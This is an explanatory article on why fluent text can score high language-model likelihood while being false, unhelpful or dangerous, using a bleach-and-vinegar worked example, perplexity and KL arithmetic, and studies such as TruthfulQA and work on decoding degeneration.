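# Why fluent text can score well on language-model likelihood while being unhelpful or harmful, and what this implies for training signals

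## What a language model's likelihood measures

A language model is a computer program, today almost always a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. The first and longest part of their training, pretraining, adjusts the network until it gives high probability to a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web. A text's likelihood is the probability the model gives it. A fluent text can have a high likelihood and still be false, useless to the person who asked, or dangerous, so developers add other training signals, which are any information that determines which outputs training makes more or less probable. How much they need to add depends on what likelihood already covers.

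### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. They illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77.

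The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities at each step. The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calculates the probability of a complete sentence with a model small enough to check by hand. The model is built from 9,332 sentences that people put to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. It predicts each word from the previous word alone, using how often one followed the other in those sentences. For example, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is about 0.33. Here are the probabilities for "i want english food", each with its natural logarithm in nats.

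| Step | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "i" opens the sentence | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| "want" after "i" | 0.33 | −1.11 |
| "english" after "want" | 0.0011 | −6.81 |
| "food" after "english" | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| the sentence ends after "food" | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| whole sentence | 0.000031 | −10.39 |

Multiplying the probabilities for a page of text gives a number too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add the logarithms in the right-hand column instead. The total, −10.39 nats, is the sentence's log-likelihood. This total always falls as a text gets longer, so people compare models using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Counting the end of the sentence as a token, the average is 10.39 / 5 = 2.08 nats and the perplexity is about 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had faced eight equally likely options at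 each step. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

Changing "english" to "chinese" makes the request six times as probable. In the same restaurant data, "chinese" follows "want" with a probability of 0.0065, and "food" follows "chinese" with a probability of 0.52, so "i want chinese food" has a probability of 0.00019 and a perplexity of about 5.6. The two requests are equally grammatical and reasonable. Their probabilities differ because the people in Berkeley whose requests make up the data asked for Chinese food more often than English food.

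### What the loss adds up to

Pretraining works by lowering a number, the loss. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities, exactly the calculation in the table with the sign turned round:

loss(x) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = −log p(x)

Write D(x) for the probability with which a text x turns up in the data. The average loss over the data is then −Σₓ D(x) log p(x). Adding and subtracting the term Σₓ D(x) log D(x) changes nothing, but it splits the average in two:

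average loss = −Σₓ D(x) log D(x) + Σₓ D(x) log [D(x) / p(x)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of D, which measures how unpredictable the data are. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(D ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. So the average loss equals the entropy of D plus KL(D ‖ p). Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) carry out the same step token by token in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They note that the entropy depends only on the data, and that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training cannot change the entropy, so the model with the lowest possible loss is the one that reproduces the whole data distribution exactly.

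Suppose that four fifths of the texts containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and one fifth with "Sydney". A model that copies these proportions has a loss of 0.50 nats, which is the entropy of the choice and the lowest loss possible. A model that gives each city a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A third model gives Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.99 and has a loss of 0.93. It would be right far more often than the other two, but it scores worst because its loss is 4.6 nats on every text that continues with "Sydney". If it gave Sydney a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite. A large model has more context than these five words and may be able to tell encyclopedias from careless forum posts. It then lowers its loss by predicting "Canberra" in the encyclopedia and "Sydney" in the forum, which reproduces the data more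 closely but brings the model no closer to a rule of telling the truth.

The identity relates a frequency, D, to a probability, p, and has no term for truth, help or harm. The algebra also doesn't depend on the sequences being language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper about sprays of particles, uses the same decomposition. A model that has learned the facts does, however, predict accurate data better. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples of "The square root of 4 is", completed by "2", and "The professor said that", completed by "he". Learning to predict either word lowers the loss for the same reason, although the first teaches the model arithmetic and the second can teach it that professors are men.

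Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that the pretraining objective is misaligned with human preferences as long as nobody can guarantee that the training text is what an assistant ought to produce. If the corpus consisted entirely of excellent answers, reproducing it exactly would be an excellent result. But ordinary web text contains much that nobody wants repeated, so the problem comes from the objective and the data together, and a remedy can start with either.

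It is hard to know how close a given model is to the minimum. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the entropy the irreducible loss and the KL divergence the reducible loss. They estimated both for small images by fitting a curve to the losses of increasingly large models, assuming that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. They could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy for language.

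The entropy of English is still not known precisely. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on web text and found that the loss per character was still falling when the models had about 10,000 characters of context. A measured loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, so a developer who sees a loss of 2 nats per token cannot tell how much of it comes from the model's shortcomings and how much from the unpredictability of writers. Scheibner and colleagues also found a markedly higher loss per character on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia, though few people would conclude from this that poems are worse writing.

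### Grammatical, probable and desirable text

A text's desirability, which likelihood does not measure, is how good it would be for the model to produce that text in a given context, by a stated standard. The term has no definite meaning without both the context and the standard. For example, a page of orbital mechanics is a good answer to an engineering student who asks how the moon landing worked, but a poor one to a six-year-old.

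The most common standard, which Korbak takes from Askell and colleagues (2021), is that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. These goals can conflict. Honest, detailed instructions for embezzling money would help the person who asks but harm somebody else, so a usable standard also has to specify which goal takes priority. That decision might fall to the developer, the company that deploys the model, its users, the people whom developers pay to compare answers, or a legislature. Korbak states that "human preferences" in the thesis means the preferences of the system's designers, and leaves aside whether those are fair. Jurafsky and Martin call alignment a very underspecified concept and ask whose needs and values it should serve.

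Likelihood also differs from desirability in that the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. Ten equally good answers have to share that total, even though all ten can be highly desirable. Every extra token lowers a text's likelihood, though a long answer may be better than a short one.

Likelihood also differs from grammaticality, although people often treat a high likelihood as a sign of well-formed text. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical but very improbable when he coined it in 1957. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability combines how likely anyone is to want to express its message with how likely the writer is to express it without an error. A grammatical sentence with a rare message can therefore be less probable than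 an ungrammatical one with a common message. For example, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When two sentences shared a message and differed by one error, the difference in their log-probabilities tracked people's judgments of how acceptable they were. Among unmatched sentences, probability was a poor guide to which were grammatical. Matched pairs work for grammar because writers mostly follow the rules of their language, whatever they have to say. Nothing similar ensures that most writers are right or that they are answering the question.

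Text can have any one of these properties without the others. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a failure from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" drew the continuation "The small dog crossed the road." The continuation is grammatical and quite predictable, but worthless as a translation. Conversely, "The moon emerge" is ungrammatical but helpful to a teacher who has asked for an example of an agreement error. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, Welleck (2025) uses the term "task mismatch" for the problem that training by maximum likelihood yields probable responses, while users want responses that are helpful, inoffensive or correct. Welleck treats the two as "approximately equal", and the quality of the approximation depends on the data and the task.

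### Why likelihood became the standard, and what comes after it

Although the match is only approximate, the field trains on likelihood partly because doing so avoids the cost of labelling text. The correct prediction at each position is the token that comes next. Training can therefore use text without annotations, an approach usually called self-supervised learning (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, too many for any workforce to label for quality.

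Another reason is that the loss falls predictably, along a smooth curve, as developers add data, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Cagnetta and colleagues forecast how steeply it falls with more data from two statistics of the text: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast the entropy of the next token drops as the context grows. The forecasts matched small models that they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Neither statistic depends on how good the text is.

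The strongest reason is that models with lower loss have tended to have broader abilities. A model trained on many lists of questions and answers gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin", after the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, so it can answer the question by predicting the next word. Korbak points to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could translate, summarise and answer questions without specific training for these tasks. Henighan and colleagues found that image models, after some further training, kept improving as classifiers even where their loss had almost stopped falling. However, Korbak also cites tasks on which larger models do worse, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that better perplexity usually goes with better results on a task but does not guarantee them.

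Developers now build an assistant in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected or synthetic documents. Post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three steps, turns the result into an assistant. The first step, instruction tuning, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on responses to instructions. The second, preference alignment, uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which provide information about what the model should not produce. In the third, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. Likelihood is therefore the usual objective from pretraining through instruction tuning, although the text changes at each stage. Developers normally start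 training on judgments of the model's own outputs, in the form of preferences and rewards, only after instruction tuning.

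## Scoring a helpful, an unhelpful and a harmful answer

Suppose someone gives a base model the prompt "Can I mix bleach with vinegar to clean the bath?" The right answer is no, because mixing bleach with an acid such as vinegar can produce chlorine gas, as the Alabama Department of Public Health warns in *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025). The table gives invented probabilities for four possible continuations.

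| Answer | Text | Relative probability (invented) | Natural logarithm (nats) | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "No, the mixture gives off a poisonous gas" | 0.20 | −1.61 | helpful |
| B | "Yes, the mixture cleans better" | 0.30 | −1.20 | harmful |
| C | "Can I mix bleach with vinegar to clean the sink?" | 0.48 | −0.73 | fluent, unhelpful |
| D | "no mix, gas make, bad" | 0.02 | −3.91 | ungrammatical, useful |

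Each probability is a share of the total that the model gives to these four texts. Other continuations would take up most of the model's probability. Out of every hundred draws that land on one of the four, about 22 would warn the user and 30 would give dangerous advice. Software that always chose the most probable of the four would produce C. Ranked from best to worst on being helpful, honest and harmless, the answers are A, D, C, B. D is in broken English, but a person holding the two bottles would understand it.

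This can happen without any fault in the model, although the numbers here are invented and don't measure how often it does. As with Canberra and Sydney, if the web contained the four texts in exactly these proportions, the model in the table would have the lowest possible loss, 1.11 nats. A model that gave A a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 would give far better advice but have a higher loss, 3.69 nats.

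### Why web text would continue in these ways

Answer A resembles the advice on health departments' pages. Answer B is plausible because many people don't know the warning against mixing bleach and vinegar. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, surveyed 502 American adults and asked which statements about cleaning products they had heard were true. Only 35% chose the statement that bleach should not be mixed with vinegar, against 58% for bleach and ammonia. This suggests that plenty of people could write cleaning tips without the danger in mind, although those who didn't choose the statement may not have believed the mixture was safe.

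B is also partly true, which helps it spread. The opening post of a thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Vinegar increases killing power of bleach*, cites a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency in support of the title. The writer adds that the sources don't mention the poisonous gas that other references describe, and asks how the mixing directions reduce it. A reply points to the dilution. A single page can therefore contain material for both A and B. A hurried commenter or a beginner in English might post D, but it is improbable because few people make those particular errors in that order.

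Answer C is an odd reply but ordinary text. Many web pages list questions one after another, so a similar question may well follow one about bleach. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, gives an example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced four more instructions, which asked for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human demonstrations and ratings (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*), replied that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's response in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a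 random webpage."

More recent base models vary in how readily they answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six of them 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each output attempted an answer, good or bad, or continued the question. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained its models on questions joined to their answers. In the bleach example, such data would move probability from C to A and B together. The model would then answer the question, but its answer might still be B.

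Welleck calls the gap between probable and useful outputs "task mismatch", a term that fits C best. The lecture treats unwanted text in the data, such as offensive comments and buggy code, as a separate problem. Removing every false claim about cleaning products from the training text would make B much less probable. C would remain probable, because a list of questions contains nothing false or harmful.

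### Comparing answers of different lengths and wordings

Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so anyone comparing answers has to decide how to handle length. Suppose that the four texts together have a probability of one in a million, and that each word, each punctuation mark and the end of the text counts as one token.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-likelihood (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
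|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −15.42 | −1.54 |
| B | 7 | −15.02 | −2.15 |
| C | 12 | −14.55 | −1.21 |
| D | 8 | −17.73 | −2.22 |

B scores higher than A on the total, but A scores higher on the average. Neither result has anything to do with poison. A's average is higher because A spreads a similar total over more tokens, some of which are easy to predict, such as "off" after "gives". The total measures how often the model would write exactly this text. The average measures how predictable the text is per token, and padding an answer with predictable words can raise it. Comparing answers with the same number of tokens avoids having to choose between the two measures.

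A small difference in length between two answers can look like a model's preference for one of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the pair's combined probability, depending on model size. The models appeared to favour the wrong solutions, which were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. When both solutions had the same length, the correct one received 46.7% to 49.3%, close to the 50% that a model would give by copying the frequencies in its data.

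The 0.20 in the example applies to one exact sentence, but there are many other ways to word the same warning. If the model spreads its warnings over more wordings than its bad advice, comparing only A with B understates how often it would warn people. The same effect can make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose a model gives half its probability to a correct answer and divides the other half equally among N wrong ones. If N is at least two, the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong answer, even though the model is wrong half the time.

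Krestnikov measured this effect by training models with two false rules instead of one. The correct solution was more probable than a single wrong solution in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Comparing the total probability of all acceptable answers with that of all unacceptable ones is therefore safer than comparing single answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) did this in *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice score is the probability of the true reference answers as a share of the probability of all the reference answers, true and false. However, no list of answers to an open question, such as the one about bleach, will be complete.

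### What a dangerous word costs

The sentence "Never mix bleach with vinegar when you are cleaning the bath." has twelve tokens, counting the full stop. If the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same, replacing one token lowers the log-likelihood by log(p/p′), where p is the probability of the original token and p′ is that of its replacement. The probabilities here are again invented.

| Change | Probability before | Probability after | Cost (nats) |
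|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" for "Never" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| "vinigar" for "vinegar" | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 9.2 |

The misspelling lowers the log-likelihood thirteen times as much as the dangerous word, "Always". It more than doubles the perplexity of the sentence, while "Always" raises it by 6%. "Always" would probably make some of the later words less likely too, so the full reduction could be more than 0.69 nats, but the extra would still come from how unusual the sentence is. A harmless synonym can also lower the score more than "Always" does. Writing "noxious" for "poisonous" in answer A lowers the log-likelihood by 3.4 nats if the token's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.01. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same criticism, noting that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant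 ones, such as the choice between synonyms.

Rare situations also have little effect on training, because training lowers the average loss over all the text. Suppose two thirds of the training sentences that begin with "Never mix bleach" or "Always mix bleach" use "Never", but a model gives the two words equal probability. Learning the right proportions would lower its loss at that position by 0.057 nats. If such a position comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by about 0.00000006 nats per token. Predicting the word "the" better by a thousandth of a nat would lower the average almost 900 times as much if "the" makes up one token in twenty. A large model may learn both. But even if it learns the proportions perfectly, a third of the bleach sentences it generates will begin with "Always".

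The standard loss weights every token equally, but a developer could give some tokens more weight than others. In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) multiply each token's loss by a weight that rises with how often the token occurs in the passage and falls with how many other passages contain it. In a passage about physics, "relativity" and "gravity" count for more, and "the" and "and" for less. They wanted models to copy less of their training text word for word. Across five models that they adapted by training a small set of added parameters, the longest copied stretch became 14% shorter on average.

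Such weights measure how distinctive a word is, which has little to do with how much harm it can cause. Tech Issues Today describes a case in which Amazon's assistant Alexa told a user to clean mould off a washing machine with "white vinegar, chlorine bleach, baking soda, and dish soap". The web page Alexa cited gave bleach and vinegar as separate methods. The answer was dangerous because it had "and" where "or" belonged, and this weighting gives less importance to words like "and". For the weights to reflect harm, somebody would have to judge which errors are harmful.

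### Knowing the answer and predicting the text

One could object that the example describes a poor model, and that a good enough one would give B a lower score because it is false. This is partly right, since a model that has learned chemistry predicts chemistry textbooks better. The largest models in Krestnikov's main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions when the wrong ones contained random errors, even though correct and wrong solutions were equally common in the data.

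But predicting which answer a document contains is a different task from knowing which answer is true. A perfect predictor might encode all the relevant chemistry and still predict B on a careless cleaning blog, just as it would predict "Sydney" in a careless forum post. Encoding the truth can even lead a model to assign falsehoods a higher probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that classifies this claim as false can then assign a higher probability to the text also calling the Earth flat.

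To study how this arises, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on sequences of two facts, each made up of a subject and an attribute. In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The models first memorised the correct pairs. Later they developed an internal signal that separated true from false first facts, which lowered their loss on the second fact. They put more probability on the correct second attribute when the first fact was true, and less when it was false. In the ideal case, with very many possible attributes, the signal lowers the loss on the second attribute by up to 0.69 nats, and the reduction is largest when half the sequences are true.

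The method depends on falsehoods clustering in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels are an imperfect measure of false claims, since an honest article can report that something did not happen. Still, the experiment shows how likelihood training can teach a model to detect false statements without teaching it to avoid them.

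A model that predicts text better may still repeat popular mistakes. Lin and colleagues separate two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned its training data well enough. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. Better learning should make such errors less common. The other cause is that some false answers have a high likelihood on the training distribution. Lin and colleagues call these "imitative falsehoods", and better learning should make them more common. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model in their test answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues chose many of their questions because the largest model got them wrong, so the mirror example illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of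 how often it operates.

B is closer to an imitative falsehood than to a slip in arithmetic, because many people could make the same mistake in much the same words. Krestnikov's experiments with consistent false rules are therefore more relevant, and in those, correct solutions gained no advantage over equally frequent wrong ones. The evidence is limited to mathematics and to models far smaller than those in commercial use. One exception was a separate experiment in which the consistent false rule corrupted only one step of a calculation, and models gave the correct solutions 55.6% of the probability.

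A model that can pick out the right answer may still not produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares the answers that models generate with a score computed from the models' internal states. It reports that for 9% of the questions, the score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Something similar may have happened when a Reddit user asked ChatGPT how to clean some bins. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar*, the recipe it gave included half a cup of vinegar and, optionally, "a few glugs of bleach". When the user objected, ChatGPT immediately replied that the two make chlorine gas and should never be mixed. This is one anecdote about a product with a great deal of training beyond likelihood, and the user's complaint may have supplied the fact. Still, the exchange is consistent with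 the model having been able to produce the correct chemistry when it wrote the recipe. Presenting the question as part of a poison centre's leaflet would make answer A more probable, because it changes which document the model has to predict.

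## Testing whether likelihood predicts quality, truth and harm

The probabilities of the four bleach answers are invented, so they can't show how closely likelihood follows desirability in a real model. To test that, a tester chooses some texts, scores them with the model, collects separate judgments of the same texts, and compares the scores with the judgments. The tester's choices at each step can change the result.

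### How to run the test

Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a version that is easy to copy in *Near-Negative Distinction*. They start from existing datasets in which people have marked several answers to the same prompt as good or as containing a particular kind of error. They pair each good answer with a flawed one and count how often the model scores the good answer higher. Because both answers share a prompt, a rare topic can't lower the score of only one.

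The score is the average log-likelihood per token, with the prompt in front:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer. The prompt affects every probability, but its tokens don't count towards the sum. Without the prompt, the score would measure how ordinary the answer is as text, and a stock phrase such as "I don't know" would score the same whatever the question.

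The per-token averages for the bleach answers are scores of this kind. If A is the good answer, the model passes the tests against B and D but fails the one against C. With total log-likelihoods, it passes only the test against D. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, is 0 between the four judgments and the averages, and −0.33 between the judgments and the totals. Averages and totals would not disagree in this way if the answers were of equal length.

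The judgments should come from people who don't know the likelihood scores. The question they answer determines what the test measures, since someone asked to rate fluency may give full marks to a false claim. A language model can rate texts more cheaply than people can, but it may favour predictable text.

A tester should use more than one summary number to compare the scores with the judgments. If quality rises with likelihood and then falls, the two trends can cancel out and give a correlation near zero. Separate results for each type of error are also useful. Laban and colleagues used 3,164 computer-generated quiz questions that ten teachers had checked. The model ProphetNet passed 80% of the tests in which the flawed question was off target, but only 58% of those in which it was badly worded.

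The choice of texts can hide a model's failures. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, showed 100 English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which they would be more likely to come across. With random pairs from Reddit, nine very different models predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then picked pairs that two models ranked in opposite order by likelihood. On these, six of the nine models predicted a person's choices significantly worse than the other participants' choices did.

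Golan and colleagues also changed sentences word by word to lower one model's probability while keeping another's high. In one resulting pair, GPT-2 gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher log-likelihood (−40) than "You can reach his stories on an instant" (−65). All ten people who saw the pair judged the second sentence more probable. Likelihood is supposed to measure how probable a sentence is, so it can fail badly even at that task on texts that somebody has searched for. Random texts are suitable for checking how a model does in ordinary use, but anyone who plans to select or train for high likelihood should also test the texts that such a search would find.

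### Quality rises with likelihood and then falls

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) compared likelihood with human ratings over a wide range of likelihoods. GPT-2 continued short openings for exactly 30 tokens each, so differences in length did not affect the comparison. The 146 crowdworkers rated 100 continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The average rating rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats (about −1.9 nats per token, or a perplexity of 7) and fell after that. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap.

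For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74 nats. Another continuation mostly repeated the opening and had a higher log-likelihood, −14 nats. A string of garbled names that followed an opening about a phone menu had a much lower one, −229 nats.

The sample is small and comes from one model, and each point on the curve averages only five texts. The raters judged overall quality, so the curve doesn't show whether likelihood predicts truth. The trap is also rare in ordinary use. When Zhang and colleagues drew many samples from the same opening, fewer than 0.5% had likelihoods above the turning point. Drawing tokens at random will therefore seldom produce such text, but searching for the most probable text will.

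Zhang and colleagues also tried to use likelihood as a guide to quality. To avoid the trap, their method discarded every text above the turning point, then favoured the more probable texts among the rest. In a study with more than 38,000 ratings, it did poorly compared with common methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time. Likelihood may therefore be good enough to separate nonsense from sensible text but not to pick out the best text.

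### Why the most probable text repeats itself

The gap between likelihood and quality is easiest to see by comparing decoding methods, which are ways of choosing tokens from a model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws each token at random. Nucleus sampling also draws at random, but only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%.

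In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling and compared it with the other decoding methods. They used GPT-2 to continue 5,000 web documents by up to 200 tokens each, then counted the continuations that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
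| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling (95%) | 13.1 | 0.4% |

The model assigned far higher likelihood to text produced by greedy decoding and beam search than to text written by people, but much of the generated text was useless. Given an opening about stranded whales, beam search repeatedly stated that their number had risen by more than 50 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, so a loop is hard to leave once it starts. Developers can train models to avoid such loops, for example with unlikelihood training, which penalises repeated tokens.

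A better search would not have helped, because the human text was less probable than the loops. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because writers avoid stating the obvious, so an informative text has to contain some words that a reader could not easily predict. The most probable text can also be too short. With a very wide beam search, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening, since every additional token lowers the text's total probability.

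Evidence from newer models supports the point about informative words. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human writers used a token outside a model's ten most probable. The average over five open models was 18%. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, the figure was 42% for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% for function words, such as "the" and "of". A method that allows only the ten most probable tokens therefore excludes many of the words that carry a text's meaning.

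Garcés Arias and colleagues also compared 300 human quality ratings with a detector's estimate of the probability that each text was machine-made. The correlation was 0.097 and not statistically significant (p = 0.092). This is only indirect evidence about likelihood, because the detector combines average log-likelihood with a measure of how varied the wording is. It gave high probabilities to both a repetitive text and an incoherent one, although their likelihoods would normally differ greatly. The average quality ratings are more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, text from beam search received 2.00 and human text 3.26.

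### Is good text close to the entropy?

If neither the most nor the least probable texts are the best, there may be an ideal level of probability in between. A biased coin helps show where it might be. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-likelihood of −51 nats. Any particular sequence with 60 heads has a log-likelihood of −67 nats, which makes it about 11 million times less probable. But there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so a total of 60 heads is far more likely than a total of 100. The entropy of 100 flips is 67 nats, and most sequences that occur have a negative log-likelihood near that value.

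In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose a similar idea for language, the expected-information hypothesis, which states that text people perceive as human-like has a negative log-likelihood close to the entropy. They expect text with a much lower value to be dull and text with a much higher value to be hard to follow. They tested this by adapting GPT-2 to write stories and another model, BART, to summarise news articles. They estimated the entropy for each prompt by averaging the negative log-likelihoods of 100 samples from the model. Five people then rated each text, with 200 texts for each decoding method and task.

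In the story task, the human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than texts outside that range. The pattern remained after Meister and colleagues divided by length. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it covers only English.

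Text can be close to the entropy and still be poor, since the model's own random samples have that value on average. Meister and colleagues treat human-likeness as necessary for high quality but not sufficient. For the four bleach answers, the entropy of the model's choice is 1.11 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.53. A, B and C, at 1.61, 1.20 and 0.73 nats, fall within one standard deviation, while D, at 3.91, falls outside. B, the dangerous answer, is closest to the entropy. On these invented numbers, a developer could use the hypothesis to separate fluent text from broken text, but not to find the warning.

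The relation between likelihood and quality can also change direction depending on whether single texts or whole collections are compared. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B trained to raise a reward, a score meant to reflect how good an output is. They measured likelihood under the reference model, which is the model before reward training. Across single texts, higher likelihood went with higher reward, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across large collections of texts, the correlation between average log-likelihood and average reward was −0.93.

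Both results can be true at once. In the ideal case, reward training produces a model q that is related to the reference model p and the reward r by

log q(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β + constant

where β sets how strongly training holds q to the reference model. In a large collection of samples from q, the average of log q(x) is almost always close to a fixed value, minus the entropy of q. The averages of log p(x) and r(x)/β must then add up to nearly the same total every time, so if one is higher, the other is lower. No such limit applies to a single text, which can have both a high likelihood and a high reward.

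The −0.93 figure is weak evidence for two reasons. Tan and colleagues calculated it from 50,000 collections, but they made these by resampling texts from only 25 combinations of decoding method and settings. They also measured quality with the reward model used to train the system, so the quality scores were not independent of the training. The study does show that a positive correlation between likelihood and quality for single texts is no reason to expect the more probable of two collections to be better.

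### False answers that compete with true ones

Raters of overall quality may miss a well-written falsehood. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, tests truth directly with questions about common misconceptions. In the main version, a model wrote an answer and the researchers judged it against reference answers. They counted any answer without a false statement as true, even "No comment", so they separately recorded whether the answer was informative.

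| Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

The largest model was the least truthful, but the smallest gave the fewest answers that were both true and informative. Some of the smallest model's answers counted as true because they didn't address the question. A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

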